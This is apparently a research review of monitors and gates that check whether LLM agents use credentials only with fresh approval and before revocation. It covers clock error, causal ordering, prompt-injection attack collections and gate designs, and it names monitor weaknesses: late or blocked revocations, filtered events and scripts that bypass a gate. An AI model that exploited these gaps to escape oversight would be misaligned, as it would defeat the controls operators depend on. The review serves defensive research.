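Heinzl and Nissl argue that a timestamp is only a value, and that a system also needs a time model that defines what the value means and what may follow from it. They collect five components of such a model from work on databases, stream processing and monitoring. For the credential log, a complete time model might look like this:

| Component | What it has to state | Possible statement for the credential log |
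|---|---|---|
| Time domain | The resolution of timestamps and the treatment of ties | Milliseconds; a revocation with the same timestamp as a use counts as earlier |
| Meaning and accuracy | What each source's timestamps mark, and how far its clock may be wrong | Tool results carry the time at which the call ended; the clock is within 0.1 seconds of true time |
| Delivery | How late a record may be, or that no limit exists | Approvals arrive within ten seconds; CloudTrail records have no limit |
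| Basis for order | Whether order comes from one source's timestamps, several sources' timestamps or recorded causes | Timestamps from different sources settle the order only if they differ by more than the combined clock error |
| Verdict policy | When a result becomes final | A Rule 1 verdict is final ten seconds after the use |

The assumed clock error can differ for each source and includes the rounding of its timestamps. If the agent's server is accurate to 0.01 seconds and an approver's laptop to two seconds, the combined error is up to 2.01 seconds, almost all of it from the laptop. This sum replaces 2ε.

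Heinzl and Nissl found that some early systems for combining security alerts stated their assumptions about clocks and delivery. Investigators in digital forensics also measure clock error. But current intrusion detectors based on provenance graphs, which record how processes and files affected one another, state no bound on clock error. Of 38 papers on such detectors, 28 either assume the recorded evidence can be trusted or treat manipulation as out of scope.

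The survey excludes cloud logs, so it doesn't directly show how designers of agent monitors handle clocks. But it suggests that people can build and evaluate detectors for years without specifying ε. An operator who takes over such a detector couldn't work out which of its verdicts fall in the undecided bands.

### Can the order of messages replace clocks?

Some facts about order don't depend on clocks. The approval service must send an approval before the agent can receive it, even if the timestamps show the opposite order. Leslie Lamport used this observation in 1978 to define causal order. One event precedes another if it happened earlier in the same process, if it is the sending of a message and the other is the receipt of that message, or if a chain of such steps connects the first to the second. Two events with no chain between them are concurrent, meaning that neither could have influenced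 the other.

Vector clocks record this order. Each participant keeps one counter for itself and one for every other participant. It raises its own counter at each event and attaches all its counters to every message. The receiver compares them with its own and keeps the larger of each pair before it counts the receipt itself. For the agent and two services, the counters might develop as follows:

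| Event | Agent | Approval service | Revocation service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval service approves k | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Approval service sends the approval | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent receives it | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent uses k at 107 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Revocation service revokes k at 108 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Revocation service sends a notice | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Agent uses k at 109 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent receives the notice at 110 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
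| Agent uses k at 112.5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

One event precedes another if none of its counters is larger than the other's matching counter and at least one is smaller. The approval (0, 1, 0) therefore precedes all three uses. The revocation (0, 0, 1) precedes the use at 112.5 but is concurrent with the use at 109, because each has a counter larger than the other's.

By true time, the use at 109 violates Rule 2. The vector clocks also show that the agent had not yet received notice of the revocation at 109, but had received it by 112.5. An investigator would probably treat the two cases differently, and exact timestamps for the revocation and the uses would not have distinguished them.

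### Causal Past Logic for agent workflows

In *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, Bollig (2026) builds this kind of test into ZipperGen, a framework in which a programmer describes how several agents cooperate. Causal Past Logic (CPL) expresses conditions for the workflow's decisions. It has "previous" and "since" operators for one agent's history, and an operator that moves to another agent's latest event that causally precedes the current one.

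The main example is a code review in which one agent tests a software change, another checks its security, and a third, the Committer, decides whether to merge it. The Committer may merge only if the visible history contains a passed test with no later failure and a security clearance with no later critical finding. Both results must be for the version proposed for merging. In CPL, the condition on the tests is roughly "at the tester's latest visible event: (status is neither failed nor pending) since (status is passed)". A "pending" status marks the start of a new test, so an earlier pass can't count for a later version.

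Suppose the tester reports a pass and later finds a failure, but the second report is still on its way when the Committer decides. The condition is true, so the merge goes ahead. Bollig notes that a monitor reading a single log of messages in the order they were sent would have included the failure and blocked the merge. CPL checks whether the Committer acted properly on the information it had, while the log-based monitor checks whether the tests had found a failure.

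For credentials, the log-based answer usually matters more, because a revocation is meant to end the use of a credential whether or not the agent has received notice. If the revocation service never contacts the agent, every use stays concurrent with the revocation, and a condition based on causal order never detects a violation. An attacker could cause the same failure by blocking the notice.

CPL handles messages that arrive out of order well. Each agent's monitor keeps a vector clock and a table of what was true at the latest visible event of every other agent, and it attaches both to each message. A receiving monitor copies a row only if the message contains newer information about that agent, so an old message that arrives late can't overwrite newer facts.

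Bollig proves that each monitor computes exactly what the formula means at the current event, and checks the proof in Lean, a proof checker like Isabelle. The proof covers an abstract version of the monitor, so the Python program that runs is still unverified, like VeriMon's log reader.

The monitor adds little overhead. For the code-review condition with four agents, it took between 0.05 and 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. These timings exclude encoding and sending the data. Message size is the main limit for large groups. In a test with 16 basic conditions, going from 2 to 32 agents raised the added data from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes and the time to process a received message from 0.15 to 0.56 milliseconds. The largest test, with eight agents, 128 conditions and 128 variables, added 58 kilobytes per message and took about three milliseconds.

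Writing the conditions may be harder than checking them. Bollig asked a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra to write two workflows from short descriptions, three times each. All six final versions were correct, but in one run the agent first placed "since" outside the operator that moves to another agent, which applied the condition to the wrong agent's history. It found the mistake through tests it had written. These results are encouraging, but two small tasks can't show how often such a mistake would go unnoticed in a real policy.

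### Ten seconds still need a clock

CPL can establish that an approval was visible to the agent that used k. If one service records both approvals and revocations, CPL can also express most of Rule 2, as "at that service's latest visible event: (status is not revoked) since (status is approved)". But its operators have no time intervals, so an approval from a year ago counts as much as one from seven seconds ago. Causal order contains no durations, and counting events doesn't help because any number of them can happen in ten seconds.

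A designer can combine causal order with clock times. CPL conditions can compare stored values, so the approval service could store the clock time of its latest approval of k, and the agent could compare that time with its own clock. The comparison has the usual error of 2ε at the ten-second limit, but there is no uncertainty at the other end of the window, because causal order already proves that the approval preceded the use. Any measured age up to 10 − 2ε seconds therefore satisfies Rule 1, even a slightly negative one.

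In *AEP*, Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) describe a protocol for agents with different owners that divides the work in a similar way. It orders evidence by a Lamport-style logical clock and a separate counter for each author, and reserves physical time for deadlines such as timeouts. Sharma and colleagues list two further designs. Hybrid logical clocks stay close to physical time but move forward whenever a message arrives with a later timestamp, so no message appears to be received before it was sent. This corrects the order of causally connected events but leaves durations uncertain. TrueTime, a Google service, returns an interval instead of a single time, which gives a monitor the range it needs to recognise an undecided case.

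When the agent requests an approval, timing the request and reply on the agent's own clock can remove most of the dependence on other clocks. Suppose the agent's software sends a request at 99.8 and receives the approval at 100.4. The service must have given the approval between those times. The approval is therefore between 8.6 and 9.2 seconds old when it is used at 109, and between 12.1 and 12.7 seconds old when it is used at 112.5. The monitor can decide Rule 1 for both uses even if the service's clock is wrong by an hour, provided the agent's clock runs steadily for those few seconds.

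The method is less useful when a person takes 40 seconds to answer. If the request went out at 60 and the approval came back at 100.4, the approval could be anywhere from 8.6 to 49 seconds old at 109. The monitor can still prove that the use at 112.5 came too late, but it again needs a bound on the approval service's clock error to confirm that the use at 109 complied.

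## What have tests on tool-using agents shown?

To check Rule 1, a monitor needs a record of the approval and the times of both events. Researchers have tried MFOTL rules on three published collections of agent runs, which rarely include approvals and have no timestamps. Other studies of temporal rules for agents count steps instead of seconds. The tests so far therefore provide good evidence about rules on order and data, but little about time limits.

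### Five rules on recorded attacks

In the study with the 24-hour consent rule, Kekatos and colleagues tested MFOTL rules on runs that other researchers had recorded, without running any agents themselves. They converted the runs into event logs and checked the logs with MonPoly and their own checker.

The runs come from three collections. AgentDojo tests whether instructions hidden in emails and other tool results can divert an agent from its user's task. STAC has 483 chains of tool calls that look harmless individually but do damage together. R-Judge has 571 records of agent behaviour, each labelled safe or unsafe.

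Each of the five rules requires an earlier approval for one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, committing money, sending data out, or changing the settings of a device or system. None has a real time limit. The formula used for STAC has a window from 0 to 1,000,000, but the "timestamps" are only sequence numbers, so the window covers the whole past.

| Collection | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
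|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 chains (71.8%) | the collection has none |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 unsafe records (23.6%) | 44 of 270 safe records (16.3%) |

The AgentDojo figures are for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which newer models have long overtaken. The collection has 6,680 attacks on that model, of which 1,931 succeeded. Across the 22 models that AgentDojo recorded without added defences, the rules flagged between 48.4 and 91.7 per cent of successful attacks and between 16.7 and 34.8 per cent of harmless runs. The figure of 29.3 per cent comes from only 123 runs, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 22 to 38 per cent.

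In 1,012 of the 1,931 successful attacks, the agent broke a rule before the last harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 342, the first violation was the last harmful call itself, so an operator could have prevented that call only by checking it before it ran.

MonPoly, VeriMon, DejaVu and the study's own checker all flagged the same 347 chains on STAC. This agreement is good evidence that the programs evaluate the formula correctly, but all four used the same converted events, so a mistake in the conversion would have affected them all.

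An early version of the conversion contained such a mistake. It recognised approvals by searching tool names for strings such as "approve" and "ack", the latter meant to match "acknowledge". But "ack" also occurs in "slack", so 595 calls to tools such as `invite_user_to_slack` and `remove_user_from_slack` counted as approvals and suppressed every later alarm in the same run. After Kekatos and colleagues corrected this and similar errors, detection on AgentDojo rose from 61.6 to 70.1 per cent.

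### Why the results mostly measure the type of action

None of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs in AgentDojo contains an approval, so each rule that requires earlier approval is broken whenever the kind of action it covers occurs. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a list of risky tool names would have produced the same verdicts.

In the banking runs, the rules flagged 97.4 per cent of successful attacks but also 79.2 per cent of harmless runs, because attackers and ordinary customers both want the agent to send money. In the travel runs, where agents seldom send money or data, the rules flagged 16.5 per cent of successful attacks and 11.1 per cent of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules could help people choose which runs to review but are too imprecise to block calls automatically.

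They also checked what share of the runs contained the information that more precise rules need:

| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Real timestamps | none | none | none |
| State before and after the action | none | none | none |

Rule 1 would be useless on these collections. They contain no approvals, so every use of a credential would violate it, and without timestamps, nobody could tell how old an approval was.

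Better logging alone would not have solved the problem for AgentDojo. Each run has a single user message, which states the task, and the agent then works alone, so the user has no opportunity to approve anything. STAC's users write more often, and in 39 of its 483 chains they use words that grant permission. But they do so before the harmful step, when an approval could matter, in only three chains.

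Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. Its policy requires the agent to get confirmation before changing any data. The simulated customers write about seven messages per run, and in 1,039 runs (52.5 per cent) they explicitly give permission before the agent makes a change, so a monitor could check rules about approvals on these runs. The study reports no detection rate for τ-bench because the benchmark measures task completion and has no labelled attacks.

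Even in τ-bench, approvals are sentences in a conversation, and none of the 26 tools records them. Someone would have to convert "yes, go ahead" into an event such as approve(k) and attach the right credential and time.

### Rules that name the payee

Kekatos and colleagues got better results from rules that use the data in each call. Their banking rule flags a transfer only if the payee has not appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in the account data. A similar rule for office work flags an email only if the recipient has not appeared earlier in a field such as a calendar entry's list of participants.

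| Task area and rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, any financial action without approval | 79.2% | 11 of 25 (44.0%) |
| Banking, transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 6 of 25 (24.0%) |
| Office work, any sending of data without approval | 42.5% | 7 of 46 (15.2%) |
| Office work, email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 5 of 46 (10.9%) |

In banking, the more specific rule nearly halved the false alarms but raised the share of missed attacks by about nine percentage points. Because there were few harmless runs, Kekatos and colleagues also combined the results for all recorded models. The specific rules removed 75 false alarms from 700 harmless banking runs and 37 from 1,376 harmless office runs. They could not have added any, because each specific rule only adds a condition to the general one.

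The improvement comes from comparing a call with earlier events, not from measuring time. The payee rule is like Rule 1, but it checks for an account lookup instead of an approval and has no ten-second limit. A late lookup record can therefore cause a false alarm, just as a late approval record can. Such a rule is also only as reliable as the source of the log content it checks.

### Timed rules and a fuller log

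The collections have no timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to test rules with time limits. Besides the consent rule, they tried one that forbids three device commands within six hours and one that requires an action to have an authorisation at most eight hours old. MonPoly accepted an action six hours after its authorisation, rejected the same action 40 hours after that authorisation, and accepted it again four hours after a new one.

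They also wrote a log of 20 events in a building's control system. MonPoly flagged all six violations and none of the seven compliant actions. One violation depended only on time. Someone started a compressor four hours after opening a damper, but the rule allowed three.

In a larger test, Kekatos and colleagues generated 1,400 artificial traces for seven rules, including cases just inside and just outside the time limits. MonPoly gave the expected verdict on every trace, and on 780 altered versions with changes such as duplicated events, changed identifiers or reordered events. MonPoly needs its input in time order, so the reordering presumably changed when the events happened, not when their records arrived. If so, the test shows that MonPoly applies the rules as defined, but not that it can recover from late records. The researchers describe the perfect scores as a check of the software,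 since they wrote both the traces and the rules.

To make realistic tests possible, they propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for every event:

- the timestamp, the actor, the tool and the action
- the object, the recipient and the source
- an approval identifier and a session identifier
- the state before the action, the state after it, and the trust domain, which shows how far to trust the event's origin

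The software around an agent has all this information when it makes a call, so recording it would add little overhead. These fields would be enough to test the three credential rules on records that arrive in order. Testing the rules on late or missing records would also require an arrival time to measure lateness and a sequence number from each source to reveal gaps.

### Steps instead of seconds

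MonPoly has also run inside a live agent system. Maris, which Kekatos and colleagues cite, uses MonPoly to enforce privacy policies. However, its designers tested Maris on three applications of their own, with 20 invented queries each.

Most other researchers have chosen logics without time limits. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) number an agent's tool calls and check rules about their order, arguments and results. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which checks such rules while the model is generating a call. ContrAgent, from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), can use one set of rules both to block calls and to evaluate finished runs. The TRAC algorithms in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) are for products whose behaviour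 consists largely of text. Oroboro, a software package from *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (Sheffler, 2025), adapts a method for testing computer chips.

| System | One step of time | Limits in seconds | What determines the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLTL | one tool call | no | the call's position in the trace |
| Agent-C | one tool call | no | the software that runs the tools adds each call to the trace |
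| ContrAgent | one action by the agent | only through an extension | the event history from the agent's software |
| TRAC | one input and one output | no | the sequence of inputs and outputs |
| Oroboro | one tool call | no | a signal just before each call |

A count of steps, like causal order, doesn't show how old an approval is. AgentLTL has an operator that limits the number of calls between two events, but it checks only the first call of one tool and the next call of the other. If the example log contained approvals as tool calls, the operator would check the use at 107 and ignore those at 109 and 112.5. Elkoussy and Perez list timing among the constraints their current scheme doesn't cover.

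Alamdari and colleagues give the example "If a valid invoice is received it must eventually be paid" and note that payment may come immediately or months later. Without a deadline, no finite trace can show that this rule was broken, and checking a deadline requires a clock.

ContrAgent comes closest to the credential rules. Its `Since` test uses recorded timestamps to calculate how long ago an event happened. With it, an operator could require the latest approval to be at most ten seconds old at every use. Xiao and colleagues describe this test as a software extension that their formal model doesn't include.

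All five systems assume that events form a single, correctly ordered sequence. This is reasonable if one program makes every call and adds it to the trace itself, because records then can't arrive out of order. The assumption fits parallel calls less well, because the program has to put them in some order. Elkoussy and Perez attribute part of the rule-breaking they observed to models that made calls in parallel when the procedure required them in sequence.

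The greater disadvantage is that such a trace contains only what passes through that program. If a security team revokes k at 108 through a separate service, the revocation does not appear in the agent's sequence of calls. Agent-C can partly remedy this by querying a tool's current state just before each call. For Rule 2, it could check with the service whether k is still valid instead of waiting for the revocation record. But Kamath and colleagues assume that this state is consistent everywhere and that no other process changes it, and a revocation by someone else would violate the second assumption. ContrAgent's designers likewise trust the agent's software to report events faithfully and leave it to others to protect the reporting channel.

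Sheffler's rules would be especially sensitive to a missing or swapped record because they specify what the next call must be. He tested them on a demonstration system from Google with one agent for greetings, one for farewells and one for weather reports. One rule requires that a transfer to the greeting agent is followed first by the greeting and then by a transfer back. If the record of the greeting were lost, a correct run would look like a violation. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three agents, all ten runs followed the rules. With a small Llama model in two of the agents, three out of ten runs broke them, for instance because the greeting agent transferred control to itself.

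No experiment in this section delayed or reordered records from real agents and then checked a rule with a time limit. Tests of monitors for out-of-order input used other data, such as artificial bank transactions and Wikipedia edits.

### How well do rules about order work?

Within these limits, temporal rules can change what agents do without preventing much useful work. Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. One rule requires the agent to identify the customer before it looks up an order, and to check that the order belongs to that customer. If the model starts to generate a call that would break a rule, Agent-C makes it generate a different one. The researchers also gave the agents a tool called `action_confirmed`, whose calls become part of the trace.

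| Model | Compliance without Agent-C | Compliance with it | Tasks completed without Agent-C | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The perfect compliance is expected, because a theorem in the paper guarantees that Agent-C allows only calls that comply with the formal rules. This result doesn't show that the rules express everything the English policy was meant to require. The number of completed tasks is more informative, because a strict safeguard could easily have reduced it. However, a task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy, so part of the increase may reflect better compliance.

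AgentLTL had more mixed effects. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial tasks with twelve kinds of procedure, such as loops and branches, running each model 360 times in each of three settings. In one setting, the software blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the model, but let the call through if the model immediately repeated it. This improved compliance for five of the seven. For Gemma-4-31B, the weighted share of rules it obeyed rose from 0.789 to 0.961.

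The warnings also raised the average share of correct answers by about two percentage points, but the share rose sharply for two models and fell for the other five. DeepSeek-V4-Pro dropped from 94.4 to 71.1 per cent. Without warnings, it had usually found the right answer while passing only 15.3 per cent of the checks on the overall order of its calls. In a stricter setting, where the software ended a run after repeated violations of the same rule, three models complied less than they had without any enforcement.

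Xiao and colleagues compared ContrAgent with two common safeguards on SOPBench, a benchmark in which customer-service agents must follow written procedures. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash and had 40 tasks in each of seven areas:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Typical extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | |
| Procedure included in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
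| A second model judges every call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The written procedure and the second model blocked most forbidden tasks, but they also stopped the agent from completing many permitted ones. ContrAgent avoided this because its rules are exact conditions on tool calls, such as a required identity check or a limit on an amount. The advantage was largest for long procedures. When a procedure had ten or more conditions, the agent with the procedure in its prompt completed 18 per cent of the permitted tasks, while the agent with ContrAgent completed all of them.

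ContrAgent also did much better than the five general rules on two of the collections that Kekatos and colleagues used. On the recorded AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o, under the benchmark's main attack, it would have reduced successful attacks from 47.7 to 11.1 per cent. The share of ordinary tasks completed would have fallen only from 72.6 to 71.8 per cent. But the list of legitimate recipients and other targets in its rules came partly from the benchmark's reference solution for each task. The operator of a live agent has no such solution, so false alarms would probably be more common.

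On R-Judge, ContrAgent detected 87 per cent of the unsafe records, and 97 per cent of its alarms were correct. Kekatos and colleagues had detected 23.6 per cent and concluded that most of the unsafe behaviour there is in the content of messages, which rules about tool calls cannot detect. The difference suggests that the choice of rules matters more than the monitor. ContrAgent can search messages and tool results for text patterns. Xiao and colleagues derived its rules from R-Judge's list of risks, so rules written without that list might detect less.

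Another test shows how much a single rule can affect a compliance score. Xiao and colleagues checked 4,464 recorded customer-service runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, against 37 policy rules. Depending on the area, Claude 3.7 solved between 25 and 60 per cent of the tasks in all four attempts, but it always broke a rule in at least one of them. Nearly all of its successful runs broke the same rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, it solved 59, 26 and 19 per cent of the tasks in the three areas four times with no violation.

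A language model could also read the whole log and judge whether the agent followed a rule. Alamdari and colleagues compared this approach with TRAC, in which a model only labels individual events, for instance as a warm greeting or a payment, and a conventional algorithm then checks the order of the labels. TRAC detected violations better, and even with a small labelling model it matched or outperformed leading models that judged complete logs. Those models became less accurate as the distance between relevant events and the number of rules grew. TRAC still depends on correct labels, so if the labelling model misses an approval, the verdict is affected as if the record had been lost.

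## Can the rule be enforced before the credential is used?

A monitor that reads logs can only audit a use after it happens. To prevent a forbidden use, the agent's software has to hold each call until a check allows or refuses it.

A gate reduces the problem of late records because it controls when the credential is used and can timestamp the use with its own clock. As long as the call goes through the gate, the record of the use can't be late or missing. Only records of approvals and revocations can still arrive late.

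### What a late record does to a gate

If an approval record arrives late, the gate refuses a use that Rule 1 allows, but the agent can ask again. If a revocation record arrives late, the gate permits a use that Rule 2 forbids, and no later correction can undo that use.

Suppose the agent requests the three uses in the example log at 107, 109 and 112.5, and the approval made at 100 again arrives at 109.6. A gate that decides immediately refuses all three, even though Rule 1 permits the first two. A gate could instead hold the request made at 107 until the approval arrives, but the approval would then be 9.6 seconds old. That leaves only 0.4 seconds to check the approval, forward the call and carry it out, and a clock disagreement of half a second would make the verdict uncertain.

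Waiting is worse under Rule 2 because it can turn a permitted use into a forbidden one. A use at 107 would have complied, since the revocation came at 108. If the gate holds the call until 109.6, the use comes after the revocation, but the gate still releases the call because the revocation record doesn't arrive until 113.

An auditor can wait for late records because the time of the use is already fixed. If revocation records take up to L seconds to arrive, a gate may be missing any revocation from the last L seconds whenever it releases a call. Holding the call longer doesn't solve this, because it also delays the use, and revocations from the L seconds before the new release time may still be missing.

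### What AgenticRV can hold and what it can only observe

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, describes AgenticRV, a Python package that can act as such a gate. Its adapters connect to three kinds of agent software and convert what happens there into events with a common format. LangGraph is a framework for building agents as graphs of steps, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents delegate tasks to one another. An adapter can hold some operations for a decision, but others it can only observe:

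| Adapter | Can hold | Can only observe |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | starting a graph, explicit state updates, calls to guarded tools | steps within the graph, model calls, completions and errors |
| MCP | tool calls, reading of resources | results, errors, cancellations |
| A2A | outgoing messages, task requests | status updates, responses |

An operator can also run the MCP and A2A adapters in a passive mode, in which they still report a request before it goes out, but nothing can stop it.

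Several monitors can check the same call, each receiving only the fields it needs. AgenticRV translates their verdicts into "permit", "reject", "inconclusive" or "error" and combines them under a policy, such as blocking the call if any monitor rejects it.

Ferrando proves that the completed actions never break a safety rule if four conditions hold:

- Every action passes through a gate.
- The gate handles actions one at a time, so it checks each against the actual history of completed actions.
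- A mandatory monitor rejects every action that would break the rule, and the gate waits for its verdict.
- A rejection or a monitor failure blocks the action, and the adapter really carries out the block.

The proof is by induction. An empty history breaks no rule, a blocked action leaves the history unchanged, and the gate releases an action only if the history would still be safe with that action added.

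The first condition is hard to meet for credentials, because if the agent holds a password, a script it writes can use the password without passing through the gate. The gate or a component behind it should hold the credential instead. Late revocations violate the third condition, because a monitor that hasn't received the revocation has no basis for rejecting the use.

### Refused attempts

A gate's log contains requests that never took effect. If a monitor checks the rule "no unapproved request ever occurs", one refused request violates it permanently. A gate that blocks on every "violated" verdict would then refuse all later requests, including legitimate ones. Ferrando therefore recommends that the gate check only whether the current request is permitted, given what has actually happened, and that a separate audit monitor record past violations. Resetting the monitor after each refusal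 is unsafe because it could erase an approval or revocation that still matters.

After a refused request, an agent can retry with a single-use approval only if the monitor doesn't count the refused request as a use. Otherwise that request uses up the approval, and the gate refuses the next attempt too.

### The AgenticRV experiments

Ferrando tested the gate on a workflow in which an agent investigates a fault, repairs the system and sends a report. A Reelay monitor required an approval within the last six monitor steps and a checkpoint within the last three before any repair. It also rejected reports that the application had labelled secret. A second monitor, an ordinary program, checked each report's destination and text. Fixed scripts chose the actions in seven sequences, which contained 34 requests, six of them unsafe. Without monitors, the gate released all six. Each monitor alone stopped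 four, and together they stopped all six. The gate never blocked a safe request, whichever monitors were active.

Reelay missed two reports, one to a forbidden destination and one that the application had wrongly labelled as harmless. The report monitor missed two repairs, one with no approval and one with an approval that was too old.

In another test, each report needed an approval for the same incident. Approvals came through LangGraph, and reports went out through MCP. With events from both adapters, the monitors blocked all six unsafe reports and released both safe ones. When Ferrando removed the incident identifiers, the gate released one report because of an approval for a different incident. When the temporal monitor received only MCP events, it had no approvals, so the gate blocked both safe reports, as it would if the approvals were late.

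Reelay also matched a separately written evaluator on all 5,910 verdicts for 1,554 short sequences. In four further runs, one per scenario, a small Llama model chose the actions, and the gate blocked the right request in the three unsafe scenarios. A guarded tool call took about 0.3 milliseconds without monitors, 0.57 with one and 1.17 with eight. These monitors returned results immediately, so the timings exclude rule evaluation.

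The tests are good evidence that the gate enforces its monitors' decisions. They don't cover late records, because completed actions always reached the monitors in order and before the next decision.

### Why filtering changes a limit counted in steps

AgenticRV orders events by delivery rather than by timestamp, and Ferrando places clock synchronisation outside the model. The limits of six and three are measured in steps rather than time. Every held request and every successful completion counts as one step, however long the agent waits between them, so an approval given an hour ago can still be only one step back.

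The step count depends on which events reach the monitor. Suppose an approval completes at step 10 and the agent then makes three diagnostic calls. Each call produces a request and a completion, so the repair request comes at step 17. The approval is then seven steps old, and the gate refuses the repair. If a filter removes the diagnostic events to save work, the same request comes at step 11. The approval is then one step old, and the gate allows the repair, although the agent's behaviour and the real times are the same.

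Lost records have the same effect as filtering. A late approval also looks more recent than it is, because its age is counted from delivery, as in a log that replaces event times with arrival times.

Ferrando says a limit in physical time would need a monitor that uses timestamps. Kekatos and colleagues kept actual clock times in their timed tests for this reason. AgenticRV's events carry timestamps, so an operator could connect a timed monitor and check Rule 1 in seconds. But if an approval arrived after later events, that monitor would receive the timestamps out of order.

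### An approval that travels with the request

An approval record can arrive late only if it is sent separately from the request. The agent can avoid this by attaching the approval to its request as a signed statement, such as "use of k approved at 100, valid until 110". The gate checks the signature and compares the expiry time with its own clock, so it no longer needs an approval record from the log. The signed statement proves that the approval came before the use.

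Wang (2026), in *ZeroGate*, describes a gate that works this way:

1. An approval service examines the exact action, including its destination and a hash of its content. It then signs a short-lived pass with a unique number.
2. Just before the call, trusted software reconstructs the description of the action from what it is about to send.
3. The gate checks that the signature is valid, that the action matches the pass, that the pass hasn't expired and that nobody has used it before.
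4. The gate marks the pass as used and stores a receipt in the same database transaction. It releases the call only after the database has saved both.

Such a pass is much narrower than a Rule 1 approval, which specifies only a credential. If the agent changes the file or recipient after approval, the gate blocks the call.

The gate now reads the clock after it gets exclusive access to the database. An early version read the clock before waiting for access, so it could accept a pass that had expired during the wait. Wang found the error with a test that kept the database locked until a pass had expired.

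Wang measured the gate with 4,800 file writes to Microsoft's cloud storage, all of which succeeded. In half of them, the software requested the approval at the last moment. In the other half, it obtained the approvals for a whole batch in advance. The final step in the table runs from handing the action to a worker process until permission to send it:

| Maximum parallel workers | Final step, approval at the last moment | Final step, approval in advance | Whole process, approval at the last moment | Whole process, approval in advance |
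|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 ms | 11 ms | 0.05 s | 4.3 s |
| 8 | 45 ms | 10 ms | 0.13 s | 1.6 s |
| 32 | 334 ms | 10 ms | 0.48 s | 2.0 s |

The times for the final step are 95th percentiles, and those for the whole process are averages. Early approval shortens the final step but lengthens the whole process, because approved actions wait for the rest of the batch. With one worker, about five per cent of the writes approved in advance took seven seconds or more from start to finish. This delay did no harm in ZeroGate, where passes lasted five minutes, but it could use up most of Rule 1's ten seconds.

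A designer can reduce this loss by requesting the approval after any slower checks. In simulations by He and Yu, a method that included scheduling short-lived evidence late reduced the number of plans with expired evidence from 440 to 12 out of 1,200. Their gateway accepts only single-use certificates that expire.

A signed expiry time still depends on two clocks, because the approval service sets it and the gate checks it. Wang says the experiment did not record the offset between the two machines' clocks, so it can't show how long a pass might remain valid after its intended expiry. If the operator has an upper bound on the difference between the clocks, the gate can subtract that bound from the expiry time.

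### Revocations the gate hasn't received

A signed approval doesn't show whether a revocation came later. ZeroGate compares each pass with a revocation number stored in its own database, but nothing updates that number automatically. Wang points out that an isolated gate can't distinguish between a revocation that never happened and one that hasn't reached it. The gate can allow calls at the risk of using outdated information, refuse calls while it is disconnected, or rely on a lease or a bound on communication delay.

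A lease guarantees that certain facts won't change before a given time. If the revocation service guarantees that no revocation of k will take effect before 110, the gate can safely release a use at 109. The drawback is that someone who revokes k at 108 has to wait two seconds for the revocation to take effect. An ordinary expiry time doesn't guarantee that nothing will change before then, but it does limit the damage, because a pass that expires at 110 can't authorise a use at 112.5, however late the revocation record is.

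A system such as Agent-C could query the revocation service just before releasing each call, which would shorten the blind interval to the time between the service's response and the credential's use. An operator could close the remaining gap by making revocations take effect at the gate. The revocation service would report a revocation as complete only after the gate had confirmed it, and the gate would check for revocations and release each call in a single atomic step.

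### Parallel calls and missing verdicts

Two parallel calls can share a single-use approval if the gate checks both before it records either use. The second condition of Ferrando's proof excludes this, and the experiments made requests one at a time. ZeroGate prevents it with the database transaction. In Wang's tests, the gate admitted one of eight processes presenting the same pass, and three of eight different passes competing for a quota of three. Wang ran each test once, so the evidence for the design comes mainly from how database transactions work.

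This protection works only among gates that share a database, so two gates in different regions with separate databases could each accept a copy of the same pass. A crash can also use up a pass without the action happening, because the gate marks the pass as used first. In one test, Wang stopped the process between these two steps, leaving the pass used but no file written. The gate correctly rejected a second attempt, and the test program completed the write from the saved request.

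The gate also needs a policy for when a monitor doesn't return a verdict in time. AgenticRV lets the operator set a deadline for each monitor and choose between fail-open, which releases the call, and fail-closed, which blocks it if the adapter is able to. A verdict that arrives after the deadline can't change the decision. For a credential that can delete data, blocking a safe call usually does less harm than releasing an unsafe one.

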